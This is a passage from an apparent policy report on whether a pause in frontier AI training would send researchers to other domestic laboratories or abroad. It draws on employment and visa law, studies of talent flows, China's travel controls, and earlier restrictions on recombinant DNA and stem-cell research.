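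| Discovery Loop, August 2026 | Google | $1.2 billion after four months | Enough for more than 5,000 automated improvement loops in four months |

The figure for Discovery Loop's experiments, from a Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg carried in December 2026, gives little idea of their size. A billion dollars buys much less in frontier AI than in most industries. The Week's *Google* (2026), a round-up of press comment on the departures, quotes CNBC's figure of $205 billion for Google's planned spending that year. At that rate, Google spends an amount equal to Discovery Loop's seed funding in a little over two days.

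xAI is the best case for the view that a newcomer can catch up. Its Grok 3 model came close to the best of its time in February 2025, nineteen months after the company's launch. But Elon Musk's wealth and connections make it an unusual start-up. A new laboratory would probably contribute little at the frontier during a six-month pause, but a three-year pause would give it time to become a serious competitor. An established rival could use a defector much sooner, because its chips are already running.

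How investors would behave is less clear. They might pay more for a start-up whose strongest competitors had stopped, or less if they expected the pause to extend to the start-up too. Some of the investors might be paused companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, put money into Discovery Loop, and The Week's round-up suggested that the founders had left on good terms. A company that promised to halt its own research could therefore still own part of a laboratory that continued, unless its promise covered investments.

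### What employment and trade-secret law can stop

A company in California has few legal means to stop its researchers from joining a competitor. Since 1872, state law has voided almost any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions, such as for someone who sells a company and promises not to compete with the buyer. Since 2024, the ban has explicitly covered agreements signed in other states, many of which enforce reasonable non-compete clauses. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's rule helped Silicon Valley outgrow its rival near Boston because engineers carried know-how from firm to firm. During a partial pause, the same movement of people and know-how would help the companies that had not paused.

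Employers in Britain have more power over departing staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of six months, or a year for senior people, and paid them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people there contacted him every week, desperate to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards.

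A long non-compete keeps a researcher from joining a rival while her knowledge becomes dated, though she still remembers what she learned. The leading American companies are so evenly matched that, after a year out of work, she may know little about frontier training that a rival has not already discovered. A non-compete gives less protection during a pause, because her old company's methods may still be the best available when the year ends, particularly if the only rivals outside the pause are well behind.

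Trade-secret law, by contrast, protects information and leaves people mostly free to move. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A federal judge ordered him to hand over his devices and temporarily barred him from work on generative AI there. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it described misconduct by departing employees but none by OpenAI, and allowed xAI to revise it.

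Copied files leave traces, such as download logs, that a company can show to a court, but memorised information leaves almost none. A memorised figure or recipe can still legally be a trade secret, though the researcher's old employer would have to show that she used it. Under the federal trade-secret statute of 2016, a judge cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what she knows, and can set conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse. California's courts have also rejected the argument that a person in a similar job will inevitably disclose her old employer's secrets.

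A researcher's memory may be worth more to her new employer than her old company's files. Suppose her old company spent $20 million and three months on a training method that failed at large scale. Even if she took no documents, she can say that the method isn't promising when someone suggests it at a meeting, and a court is unlikely ever to hear of it.

Leaving code behind may also be less of an obstacle than it used to be. Discovery Loop said that it had built its own tools within days of launching, including a version-control system and software to schedule work on its cluster. These are fairly standard, and a full system for training frontier models would take longer to rebuild. But as AI gets better at writing software, laws that stop people from taking code will protect a paused company less, and the choice of what to build will matter more.

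### Safety as a recruiting advantage

Easy movement between companies could also spread caution. In his second pacing essay, Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top. He says it works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

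Some evidence suggests that researchers have this sort of influence. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Staff say that they helped to move OpenAI away from resisting regulation, but the company attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology.

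Recruitment figures are also consistent with Amodei's account. A 2025 report on the technology workforce by the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But Anthropic was growing fast, its shares were rising and programmers liked its models, so the figure does not show how much its reputation for safety contributed.

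Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that candidates' stated reasons for choosing Anthropic are reliable. A candidate who wants a job there has to fit its culture, and may therefore praise a practice that mattered little to the decision. The company the candidate turned down would then overestimate how much the practice helps with recruiting. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads its rivals to race too, and that its safety standard is still "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, Mowshowitz doubts that it is worth racing to superintelligence as well as competing on safety.

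Even if candidates are sincere, rivals will copy only the practices that cost less than the recruits are worth. A company that pays some researchers tens of millions of dollars can easily afford to give outside evaluators a desk. Halting frontier training could cost it billions in sales, and a few dozen better hires would not make up for that. The race to the top therefore explains how evaluations spread better than it explains how a pause would. A company that paused alone might still attract cautious researchers from its rivals. This would offset some departures but leave the rivals' staff less cautious on average.

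Employees can also lose faith in a company they chose for its caution. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic looking for a more careful approach than OpenAI's, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), and when he resigned he left the industry. By then, Anthropic had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anyone who had joined because of that pledge could do little about its removal except complain or resign.

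### Moves after the September pledges

No known published account describes a researcher joining or leaving a company because of the slowdown pledges of September 2026. The best-known departures came just before the pledges. Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's first essay. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), published the day before the essay, reported that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were moving into independent safety research. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), an article about interviews with eight former employees of the leading companies, describes people going into independent auditing and public advocacy. Discovery Loop was hiring throughout the autumn, but no evidence connects its recruits with the pledges.

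This absence is weak evidence that people would stay at their companies during a real pause, because the pledges barely affected researchers' projects and people negotiating a new job seldom announce it. Companies could provide a much better test by publishing how many capabilities researchers left for competitors each quarter, with a separate count for those whose projects had stopped.

### A law that covers every domestic developer

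Everything so far depends on a nearby company being free to continue. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. But their approval did not oblige either of them to turn away a researcher from a paused rival. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

A national law could forbid the work at every employer. A researcher could still move from Anthropic to OpenAI, but the same projects would be prohibited there. Such a law would not conflict with California's ban on non-competes, because she would remain free to change jobs. Investors would also have little reason to fund a new domestic laboratory for work it could not legally do. Companies that rent out chips could help with enforcement, since a start-up would probably need one of them to train a frontier model.

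How many researchers moved to other domestic companies would depend heavily on how the pause was worded. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A pause with the same threshold would exempt a start-up like Discovery Loop, which has plenty of money but few customers, and researchers who wanted to continue their work could move there. A limit based only on the size of a training run would still allow smaller experiments that improve methods. An exemption for defence work would create another domestic employer, with government money and possibly its own chips. A law in California alone would leave companies in Texas or Washington state free to recruit, with no visa required.

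A federal law without these gaps would mostly stop researchers from moving to another domestic company to train frontier models, except in secret. Those who still wanted to train them would have to break the law or work for an organisation abroad.

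## Moving to another country

Many people at American laboratories would be going home if they joined a Chinese developer during an American pause. KrASIA, an Asian business news site, cites a Paulson Institute study in which 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Others might prefer Europe, the Gulf or Singapore, or stay where they are and work remotely for a foreign laboratory.

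### Where leading researchers work

The most detailed recent figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. The 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of these authors from first degree to current employer. They treat the country of a person's first degree as that person's country of origin.

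| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of authors working in the US | 46% | 34% |
| Share of authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in the US for each US-origin author in China | 46 | 30 |

The United States keeps 89% of the researchers who took their first degree there, South Korea 77% and Europe 60%.

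China now employs more of these researchers than any other country, but it still has a net loss of people because it educates so many. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts China's share of jobs in 2025 at 40.6%. Out of every 10,000 authors, China educated 5,700 and employs 4,060, a net loss of 1,640, while the United States educated 1,300 and employs 3,420. The study's own totals, from a slightly larger sample, are a net loss of 1,729 for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. In 2022, China's net loss was about 1,900 per 10,000.

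Two changes contributed about equally to China's larger share. More of the authors had Chinese first degrees, and a higher proportion of those graduates worked in China. If that proportion had stayed at 57%, the first change alone would have raised graduates working in China from 26% of all authors to about 32%. The higher proportion raised the figure to 39%.

The net loss and the 30-to-1 ratio compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, which may be decades later, so they don't measure yearly movements. A researcher who studied in Beijing, spent ten years at Google and then went back to Beijing counts as Chinese talent that China retained. If an American pause sent hundreds of such people home, they would appear in the study as a rise in Chinese retention. A pause seems most likely to cause this kind of move, yet the ratio would fall only because fewer Chinese-origin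 researchers remained in the United States.

Conference authors are also a poor proxy for the staff of frontier laboratories. The leading companies publish little about how they train their best models, so an engineer who keeps a huge training run going may never submit a paper, while a doctoral student with one good result on a small model is in the sample. Peking University is now the top workplace in the ranking. Google held that position in 2022, and some of the change may reflect companies publishing less. NeurIPS has also grown greatly since 2019, when it accepted 1,428 papers, and its authors are now a less select group.

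The method has changed too. Earlier editions used a much smaller random sample. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the career histories now come from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details. Ma and Yang processed them with AI tools and human checks. If Chinese authors fill in their profiles more completely than others do, part of the shift since 2022 is an artefact. This is unlikely to explain most of the shift, because a separate count also shows a move towards China. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers there, up from 29% in 2019, according to figures from The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

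### How many go back

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 NeurIPS authors from 2019 who had taken their first degrees in China and were then working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so the 87 would include anyone who had moved to an American company's office in Asia.

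Ten departures in six years is a little under 2% a year. The departures came during a period of visa delays, criminal cases against Chinese scientists that often collapsed, and growing opportunities in China. But researchers could do frontier work in the United States throughout, and a pause would change that. Suppose, for illustration, that a three-year pause tripled the yearly rate. Of 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers, about 146 would return instead of 51, so the pause would account for about 95 of the returns.

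Those who went back might be important out of proportion to their number. Of the ten, two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. When he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, Apple was interested in hiring him and research posts were open at Stanford and MIT, according to the Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company. A pause could strengthen that motive, since a founder could not build a frontier laboratory in a country that had paused.

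*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, examined the researchers behind the first five papers from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that 24% had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent only a year there. Their June 2026 update, from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Most of the thirteen people who had spent five or more years in the United States also returned to China, and length of stay did not predict who would return.

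The 70% figure is compatible with the 10% that Sheehan and Zhuang found, because the two studies chose their people differently. Everybody in the DeepSeek study had written a paper with a Chinese company. If 1,000 Chinese researchers worked in the United States, 100 went home and 20 of those joined DeepSeek, a survey of DeepSeek's American-trained staff would find that all 20 had returned, although 90% of the original group had stayed. The DeepSeek figures therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a researcher at Google or OpenAI is to leave.

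They are much better evidence that China can staff a frontier laboratory largely from its own universities. This weakens one part of the displacement claim and strengthens another. If DeepSeek can find good people at home, an American defector adds less to what it would have done anyway, so the leakage rate is lower. But DeepSeek also progresses faster on its own, so it would close more of the gap during an American pause even without defectors. People with foreign experience still seem to matter to DeepSeek. The 80 authors with any American affiliation have the most citations of any group in the study, and only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had worked solely at Chinese institutions.

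### What researchers look for abroad

A survey from 2019 gives some idea of why AI researchers move, although it predates ChatGPT and most of today's Chinese laboratories. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, contacted 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or a similar conference, and 524 replied. The researchers chose which factors would matter to them in a move to another country:

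| Factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations in the country | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to come | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties where they live now | 24% |

They also named the countries they had more than a 25% chance of moving to within three years. Of those living outside the United States, 58% named the United States. Britain followed with 35%, then Canada, Switzerland and France, which had 16%. China had a lower share than France and appealed largely to people who had studied there. Of those who took their first degree in China and lived elsewhere, 53% named it.

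People can evidently admire a country's science without wanting to live there. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention a 2012 poll of 2,314 readers of the journal *Nature*, mostly American and European academics, in which more than 60% expected China to be doing the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% would have moved there. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has since introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, but still has trouble attracting foreigners.

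A pause would worsen professional prospects in the US, the factor that nearly everyone in the survey chose. In 2019 a move from California to Beijing usually meant worse prospects, but during an American halt it might mean better ones, at least for someone who cares only about frontier training. The halt would not change the other reasons people gave, such as family, politics and where they want to live. Those reasons count most against China for researchers with no Chinese background, who would also have to learn the language or rely on English-speaking colleagues. Chinese-born researchers face the opposite situation in the US. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many already work in their second language, and in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% reported feeling racially profiled by the US government.

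Security vetting narrows the options further. A private Chinese company can hire a foreigner it trusts, but a secret state project almost certainly would not hire one, and might be wary even of a Chinese citizen who had recently left an American laboratory. American defence laboratories usually require citizenship for classified work. A covert project in either country would therefore have to rely mainly on people already inside its own system.

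### Visa deadlines in the United States

American immigration rules could push people abroad who would rather stay. Many foreign researchers hold an H-1B visa, which ties the holder to a sponsoring employer, or an O-1, for people of extraordinary ability. Fragomen's *United States* (2026), a bulletin from an immigration law firm, explains that when the job ends, the government can allow holders up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or prepare to leave the country, whether they resigned or lost their jobs. The grace period is discretionary, and refusals became more common in 2026.

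In September the Trump administration proposed to abolish the grace period that H-1B visa holders have after losing a job. They would have to leave the country as soon as their employment ended, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The Department of Homeland Security reasoned that employers would either give the jobs to equally qualified Americans or petition for the workers again. The change was still a proposal on 27 November, according to Cedar News' *Is DHS Removing It, and What Applies If You Are Laid Off* (2026).

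The effect of these deadlines in a pause would depend on what companies did with their staff. A researcher who stays on the payroll and moves to safety work keeps her sponsor. If her company dismisses her, she has at most two months to find another sponsor, at a time when other frontier companies may be dismissing people too. Without a grace period, she would need a new sponsor before her last day at work. She might take an ordinary software job, or a university post if one came up quickly enough. Otherwise she has to leave the country, even if she supports the pause, and a laboratory in Paris or Beijing may be the first to offer her a job.

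A second proposal would mostly affect people who have not yet arrived in the United States. *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026), from the US immigration agency USCIS, sets out a fee of $103,265 for each petition that counts towards the annual limit on H-1B visas. Universities would be exempt, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026), which adds that the courts had already struck down an earlier $100,000 charge. The immigration site Visatrax notes that the fee would not apply when an existing H-1B holder changes employer, so it would not stop a researcher at a paused company from moving to another American one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objected that demand might fall so far that some of the 85,000 visas would go unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

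A frontier company would probably pay the $103,265 fee to hire someone it was already offering millions. Start-ups and ordinary employers are more likely to hesitate, and they hire many of the graduates who later become frontier researchers. If the fee takes effect, more Chinese graduates may stay in China with or without a pause, so a pause would not account for everyone who stays.

### Other places with laboratories and chips

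Researchers who would not consider China have other destinations, but none has both comparable laboratories and a comparable number of chips. Europe has Mistral and AMI Labs in Paris, and Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Its public supercomputers are small by frontier standards. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a quarter of the number in xAI's first large data centre in 2024. The Gulf states have money and electricity. The United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus with American partners in May 2025, but it needs American export licences for its chips, which gives the US government some influence over how it uses them. Singapore has two universities in the Carnegie Endowment study's top 20 workplaces, but very little land or power for data centres.

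An American company could also move the work abroad. If a law halted frontier training only in the United States, Google or OpenAI could transfer a team to an existing office in London or Zurich. The researchers would keep their colleagues, their unvested shares and most of their tools, so most of the usual deterrents to leaving would disappear. A law that bound the company worldwide would prevent this, and researchers who wanted to continue the work would face the harder choice of joining a foreign employer.

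### China's controls on travel

China has been making it harder for its own specialists to leave. Rules that came into force on 15 September 2026 let officials ban citizens from leaving the country if they are judged a danger to its "industrial or technological security". Officials can also ban people who break the rules on importing and exporting technology, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. People who commit offences abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, so outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only from actual cases.

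Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that relatives of some AI and chip specialists now need permission to travel abroad, according to a Ukrainian summary, UNN's *Китай обмежив виїзд за кордон для родин фахівців зі ШІ* (2026). The aim is to stop knowledge from leaking out. A specialist whose husband and child cannot join her has a strong reason to come home from a conference. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving their engineers shares to keep them.

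China's exit controls would help enforce a pause that China had joined. If America paused and China did not, the controls would help Chinese laboratories by making it harder for Chinese researchers to leave the country, though they do this without a pause too. But they might also deter the people in America whom those laboratories want to recruit. A Chinese citizen at OpenAI who is thinking of spending a three-year pause in Beijing may be unable to come back when it ends, so she has more reason to wait and see how long the pause lasts. The controls would not deter someone who intends to return to China for good.

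### The American rule on "US persons"

The United States has also restricted people's work for foreign companies without restricting their travel. On 7 October 2022, as part of a package of controls on Chinese chip-making, the Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, anyone physically in the United States, and American companies.

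Firms reacted within days. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, China's leading producer of flash memory. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, which gives a rough idea of how many senior people had to reconsider their positions. There seems to be no complete count of those who left. Nobody produced evidence for a widespread online claim that every American in the industry had resigned at once.

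Some people kept their posts, including Gerald Yin, who had spent decades in Silicon Valley before founding the Chinese toolmaker AMEC. He was an American citizen in 2022 and stayed on as the company's head. By 2025 AMEC's annual report listed him as a Chinese national. In 2023 the Commerce Department relaxed the rule for Americans working for companies headquartered in allied countries. An American engineer at ASML, for example, no longer needed her own licence for work that ASML could lawfully do.

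China's chip industry carried on, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made using an advanced process. Many in Washington had expected the controls to prevent this. We can infer little from it about the effect of losing American staff, because the same package restricted equipment, and Chinese firms had stockpiled machines and hired local engineers. The rule is clearer evidence that a government can make companies remove people from sensitive work very quickly, even on another continent, when those companies fear losing access to American technology.

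A pause law could apply the same definition to frontier AI training, but it would affect researchers unevenly. An American citizen who joined a laboratory in Beijing or Abu Dhabi would still be breaking the law and could face prosecution if she returned. A Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa would no longer be covered once she left the United States. Visa holders like her also have the fewest ties to the country, so the rule would be weakest for the group most likely to go to China. Permanent residents could give up their residence and citizens their citizenship, but that would be a serious loss for anyone who hopes to return after the pause.

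### Working remotely for a foreign laboratory

Belrose expected remote work to let researchers join foreign laboratories without leaving home. This would certainly cost them less than moving. In the earlier illustration, a researcher who loses $2 million by moving and gains $1 million a year moves only if she expects the pause to last at least about 2.2 years. If half of that loss came from relocating and half from forfeited shares, a remote job would cost her only the $1 million in shares, and she would accept it if she expected a pause of about one year. But she may value a remote job less because she would work at night, have limited access to the laboratory's systems and be unable to tell her friends what she does. If the remote job is worth half as much to her as the job on site, she would again need to expect a pause of about 2.2 years.

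The laboratory would also get less from a researcher working remotely, because unwritten know-how is harder to pass on over video. A cautious employer would hesitate to give a stranger in another country access to its code and weights, since she might be reporting to her own government. She could still advise it without that access, for example in a two-hour weekly call about what her old company has already tried.

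Governments could fairly easily forbid people from openly working remotely for a foreign laboratory. The definition of a US person includes everyone on American soil, so a rule modelled on it would apply to a Chinese researcher in San Francisco who worked for a laboratory in Hangzhou, but it would stop applying if she flew there. An H-1B holder would also lose her right to stay if she left her sponsor for a foreign employer. Salaries leave bank and tax records, and sustained work on a foreign cluster generates network traffic.

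Secret work is harder to stop. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had involved himself with two technology companies in China while Google was still paying him. Remote workers have also deceived employers. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that North Koreans with false or stolen identities had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. A researcher who secretly advised a foreign laboratory during a pause ought to find it easier to avoid detection than those workers did, because they had to hide from their employers, while the laboratory would help her hide from the government.

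None of the studies of where researchers work would detect someone who secretly advises a foreign laboratory, because the studies record only the employer that a person lists on a paper or public profile. To find out how common such work had become during a pause, a government would have to rely on informers, financial records and occasional prosecutions.

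## Where scientists went when earlier research was restricted

Scientists and governments have restricted certain kinds of research several times since the 1970s, usually in one country while other countries continued it. A few of the affected researchers emigrated. Many more continued at home, with other funding or with methods that the rules did not cover.

### Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues cut out individual genes, joined them to small loops of DNA and grew copies in bacteria. Cohen (2013) recalls in *DNA cloning* that within months he and a colleague had combined genes from unrelated bacterial species. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments.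 The request had no legal force, but biologists broadly respected it until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on provisional safety rules in February 1975. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines for the institutions it supported.

*Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995), a case study of the race to make human insulin, treats the whole period up to June 1976 as a two-year halt. No prominent biologist seems to have emigrated because of it. Biologists had little reason to leave, since the request applied everywhere and looked temporary. They worked on neighbouring problems instead. Groups at Harvard and at Cambridge in England found much faster ways to read DNA, and a group at MIT built an artificial gene from chemicals.

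The 1976 guidelines caused more travel than the halt had. They set four levels of containment, from P1, close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which few laboratories other than military germ-warfare centres could meet. Cloning natural human DNA required P4. This was a serious obstacle for anyone who wanted to use bacteria to make human insulin as a replacement for the cattle and pig insulin that diabetics then used.

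Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard could clone rat genes without leaving the area. It spent a year in MIT's P3 laboratory while Harvard finished its own, and by July 1978 its bacteria were making a form of rat insulin (Harvard Crimson, 1978). To work on the human insulin gene, Gilbert took a team to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. He remembers flying over with "a laboratory in a kit" and working there for a month (DNA Learning Center, *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*). Biogen, a new biotechnology company, paid for the trip. Chira (1978) reported in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* that a contaminated tube ruined the results. The team noticed only after a great deal of work, and did not have enough time left to start again.

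The drug company Eli Lilly arranged for Axel Ullrich, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to work at one of its facilities in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. His materials also became contaminated on the journey. While he was in France, he decided to leave his San Francisco laboratory, after quarrels over credit and patents, and join a start-up a few miles from it.

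The start-up was Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, and it had already become the first to make human insulin in bacteria. Its partners at a hospital near Los Angeles assembled the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue, and the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. Genentech could therefore do its cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. The team succeeded on 24 August 1978, and Lilly was selling the insulin by 1983.

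Gilbert went to Porton Down because laboratories that met the American containment standard were scarce, not to escape regulation. Ullrich's trip is the better example of someone looking for looser rules. Genentech won only partly because of the gap in the guidelines. Stern argues that the company could concentrate on a product while university laboratories also had to train students and answer scientific questions, and that Gilbert would have been much further from a usable drug even if his experiment had worked. Still, the rules held back two of the best academic groups in the field and left a company using another method free to continue.

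Others broke the rules without leaving. In January 1977, UCSF researchers cloned DNA using a loop of DNA that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. They stopped when the laboratory's director heard of the violation, and later repeated the work with certified material. The public learned of the violation only some months after they published. Stern leaves open whether it was an honest mistake.

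A local ban had clearer effects on where people worked. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped P3 and P4 experiments, and the ban lasted seven months. The dispute was one reason Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved his cloning work to Cold Spring Harbor, in New York, and then to the California Institute of Technology. In 1978 his group there published a library of cloned fragments that covered most of the human genome. He returned to Harvard a few years later. The NIH began to loosen its guidelines in January 1979, and biologists could soon clone most human genes without a germ-warfare laboratory.

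### Embryonic stem cells, 2001 to 2009

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists usually destroyed an embryo to obtain them. Under the rule, federal money could support work only on cell lines, or self-renewing cultures, that already existed on that day. Bush said more than sixty such lines existed, but five years later researchers could use only 21. The rule had no end date and lasted until President Obama lifted it in March 2009.

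The rule did not ban any research. Furman, Murray and Stern (2010) point out in a draft of *Growing Stem Cells* that scientists could still study newer lines with private, state or local money. Those who also had federal grants needed a physically separate laboratory for their work on the newer lines.

Roger Pedersen, the best-known emigrant, left UCSF for Cambridge in England. Levine (2006) notes in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* that Pedersen decided to leave before Bush announced the rule and gave political uncertainty as a key reason. In 2007 Pedersen's new group described a type of mouse stem cell that closely resembles the human kind. A team from the NIH and Oxford reported the same discovery in the same issue of *Nature*, so the field would have had it that year even if Pedersen had given up research. California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell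 Researchers* names two more emigrants, Edward Holmes and Judith Swain, who left senior posts at the University of California, San Diego.

To find out whether stem-cell scientists in general, and not just a few famous ones, were unusually likely to leave, Levine surveyed 365 of them in autumn 2005, and then 1,029 biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. Stem-cell scientists in states that restricted the research rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for age, tenure and anything else that made those states less attractive.

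Levine also asked about job offers. According to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts to have had an offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* quotes Levine's warning that there were "too few international offers" for firm conclusions. The figures also don't show how many of these scientists moved.

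The addresses on researchers' papers are better evidence of where they moved. Among human embryonic stem-cell scientists who moved to another city, the share going abroad rose in 2003, but not by enough to rule out chance, and it soon fell back. The share going to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%, the average for life scientists.

In November 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years, which made the state attractive to scientists. Connecticut followed with $100 million, and New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland with smaller sums. Lawsuits delayed California's first grants until April 2006, but the promise of funding was enough to help with recruiting. In Levine's survey, 34% of job offers to stem-cell scientists came from California, compared with 11% of offers to other researchers. PBS NewsHour later counted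 almost 50 stem-cell researchers whom Californian laboratories had recruited. Critics told Capitol Weekly that the state would probably have led in stem-cell jobs anyway, which is fair, given its universities and biotechnology companies. By 2007 the states together were providing $250 million a year for embryonic stem-cell research.

Studies of the country's scientific output seem to disagree. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found 132 papers up to the end of 2004 that had used human embryonic stem cells, with American publications falling behind foreign ones after 2002. That gap could have appeared simply because science was growing faster elsewhere. To allow for this, the published version of *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared stem-cell research with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also took off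 in 1998 and that the rule did not affect. It counted American and foreign papers that cited the founding studies of each field. American stem-cell output fell 35–40% short of the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery.

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues followed the field to 2010 and found no significant effect on the total. They divided other countries into those whose policies allowed the research ("flexible") and those whose policies severely constrained it, usually by making it illegal.

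| Share of publications | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem-cell research | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two results are compatible because the field was tiny at first. Vakili and colleagues count 1,847 papers by 2010, only 42 of them from the first five years, so even a large early shortfall would barely affect the total.

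The bottom row of the table is more relevant to a legal pause than the top one because it covers governments that constrained the research itself. Their scientists' share was less than half of what it was in the comparison fields. In the top row, the government withdrew only some of the money, and scientists found other funding. Shares always add up to about 100%, so the table cannot show how much of the missing German or Japanese work other countries did instead.

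The American rule did reduce the work it was aimed at. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the United States did well in the field as a whole but lost most of its strength in deriving new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues add that researchers in countries with flexible rules increased their efforts in that area. They also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as a real opportunity for their countries. This partly supports Belrose's prediction that outside governments would take advantage of a pause, though the interviews do not show how much extra those governments spent.

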